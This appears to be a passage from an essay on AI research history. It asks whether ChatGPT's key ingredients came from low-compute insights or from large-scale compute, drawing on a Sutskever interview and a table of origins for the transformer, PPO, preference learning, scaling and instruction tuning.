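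Patel objected that people had recognised the transformer's importance only after testing it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how SSI would find the next transformer among fifty ideas without a cluster like its rivals'. Sutskever replied that SSI's $3 billion went further than it seemed, because larger companies use much of their hardware to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects. Patel answered that, by public estimates, OpenAI spent $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone.

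As in 2016, Sutskever was working for a small laboratory that could compete only if ideas mattered more than hardware. That doesn't make him wrong, and his examples are accurate, but they show how much compute it takes to try out a good idea, and finding the idea's limits can take thousands of times more.

Other research leaders see less need for new ideas. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, argues in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that the fundamentals for AGI already exist: transformers, pretraining at scale and reasoning. According to Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), Chen still believed in scaling laws in June 2026 and did not think pretraining was dead. After the mathematical discoveries of that October, it is hard to argue that progress was about to stall when Sutskever spoke. But it is unclear whether the discoveries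 came from hardware or new methods, because OpenAI keeps its training methods secret.

### Where ChatGPT's ingredients came from

ChatGPT is a better test because the origins of its main parts are public. If insight mattered most, the parts should have come from experiments that used little compute. If compute mattered most, the important steps should have used a lot of it. If critics such as Karen Hao are right, most of the parts should have come from other laboratories.

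Pretraining followed by fine-tuning has several possible inventors, including Jeremy Howard of Fast.ai. Latent Space's *The End of Finetuning* credits him with inventing ULMFiT, GPT-1's closest predecessor. Fast.ai's mission was to do more deep learning with fewer resources, so Howard relied little on scale.

The chat format wasn't new either. TwinMind's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, a machine-written summary of a Schulman interview, mentions Google's earlier chatbots Meena and LaMDA. People used them mostly for fun, talking to invented characters, rather than for practical tasks such as reorganising code. OpenAI came to chat through other projects. Its original GPT-3 needed elaborate prompts with examples, so the company trained models to follow plain instructions, while Schulman worked on WebGPT, which answered questions.

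| Ingredient | Origin | What it took | View it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, the rule for updating parameters | Kingma and Jimmy Ba, 2014, before OpenAI | very little compute | insight, from elsewhere |
| Transformer | Google, 2017 | 12 hours on eight graphics cards for the smaller model | insight, from elsewhere |
| Pretraining, then fine-tuning | Google, 2015; ULMFiT and GPT-1, 2018 | a month on eight cards for GPT-1 | insight, mostly from elsewhere |
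| PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm | OpenAI, 2017 | tests on simulated robots and Atari games | insight, from OpenAI |
| Learning from human preferences | OpenAI and DeepMind, 2017 | about $61 in computing and labour for an Atari run | insight, partly from OpenAI |
| Very large models | power laws from Baidu, 2017; scaling laws and GPT-3 from OpenAI, 2020 | about 3,650 petaflop/s-days for GPT-3 | compute |
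| Following instructions | OpenAI, 2022 | less than 2% of GPT-3's compute, plus about 40 contractors | insight, from OpenAI |
| Chat format | Google's Meena and LaMDA, among others | an existing language model | enlarging ideas from elsewhere |

Hao's criticism applies to the network and how OpenAI pretrained it, but not to the later training that turned a program that continues text into one that answers questions. OpenAI developed that training itself or with DeepMind.

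Only one row clearly supports compute, but the rows are not equally important. Preference training could hardly have turned GPT-1 into a useful assistant, because GPT-1 contained too little knowledge. Scale alone was not enough either, since OpenAI had offered GPT-3 to developers since 2020 and it never had anything like ChatGPT's success.

By 2022, Google could have used every ingredient in the table. It had invented the transformer, had chatbots and more hardware than OpenAI, and could read OpenAI's papers. OpenAI gained part of its advantage by putting a working combination on a public website, which required neither a new idea nor an unusually large computer. Brockman's surprise at the response suggests that OpenAI had not planned this advantage.

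The table includes none of the algorithms team's image models. The team's closest links to ChatGPT are Tim Salimans's work on GPT-1 and the use of weight normalization in the sentiment neuron, one of GPT-1's forerunners. The early OpenAI research that mattered most to ChatGPT came from Schulman, Paul Christiano and their colleagues, who were studying how to train agents. A manager in 2017 would have had trouble recognizing this work as the future of language models, because the experiments used simulated robots and Atari games.
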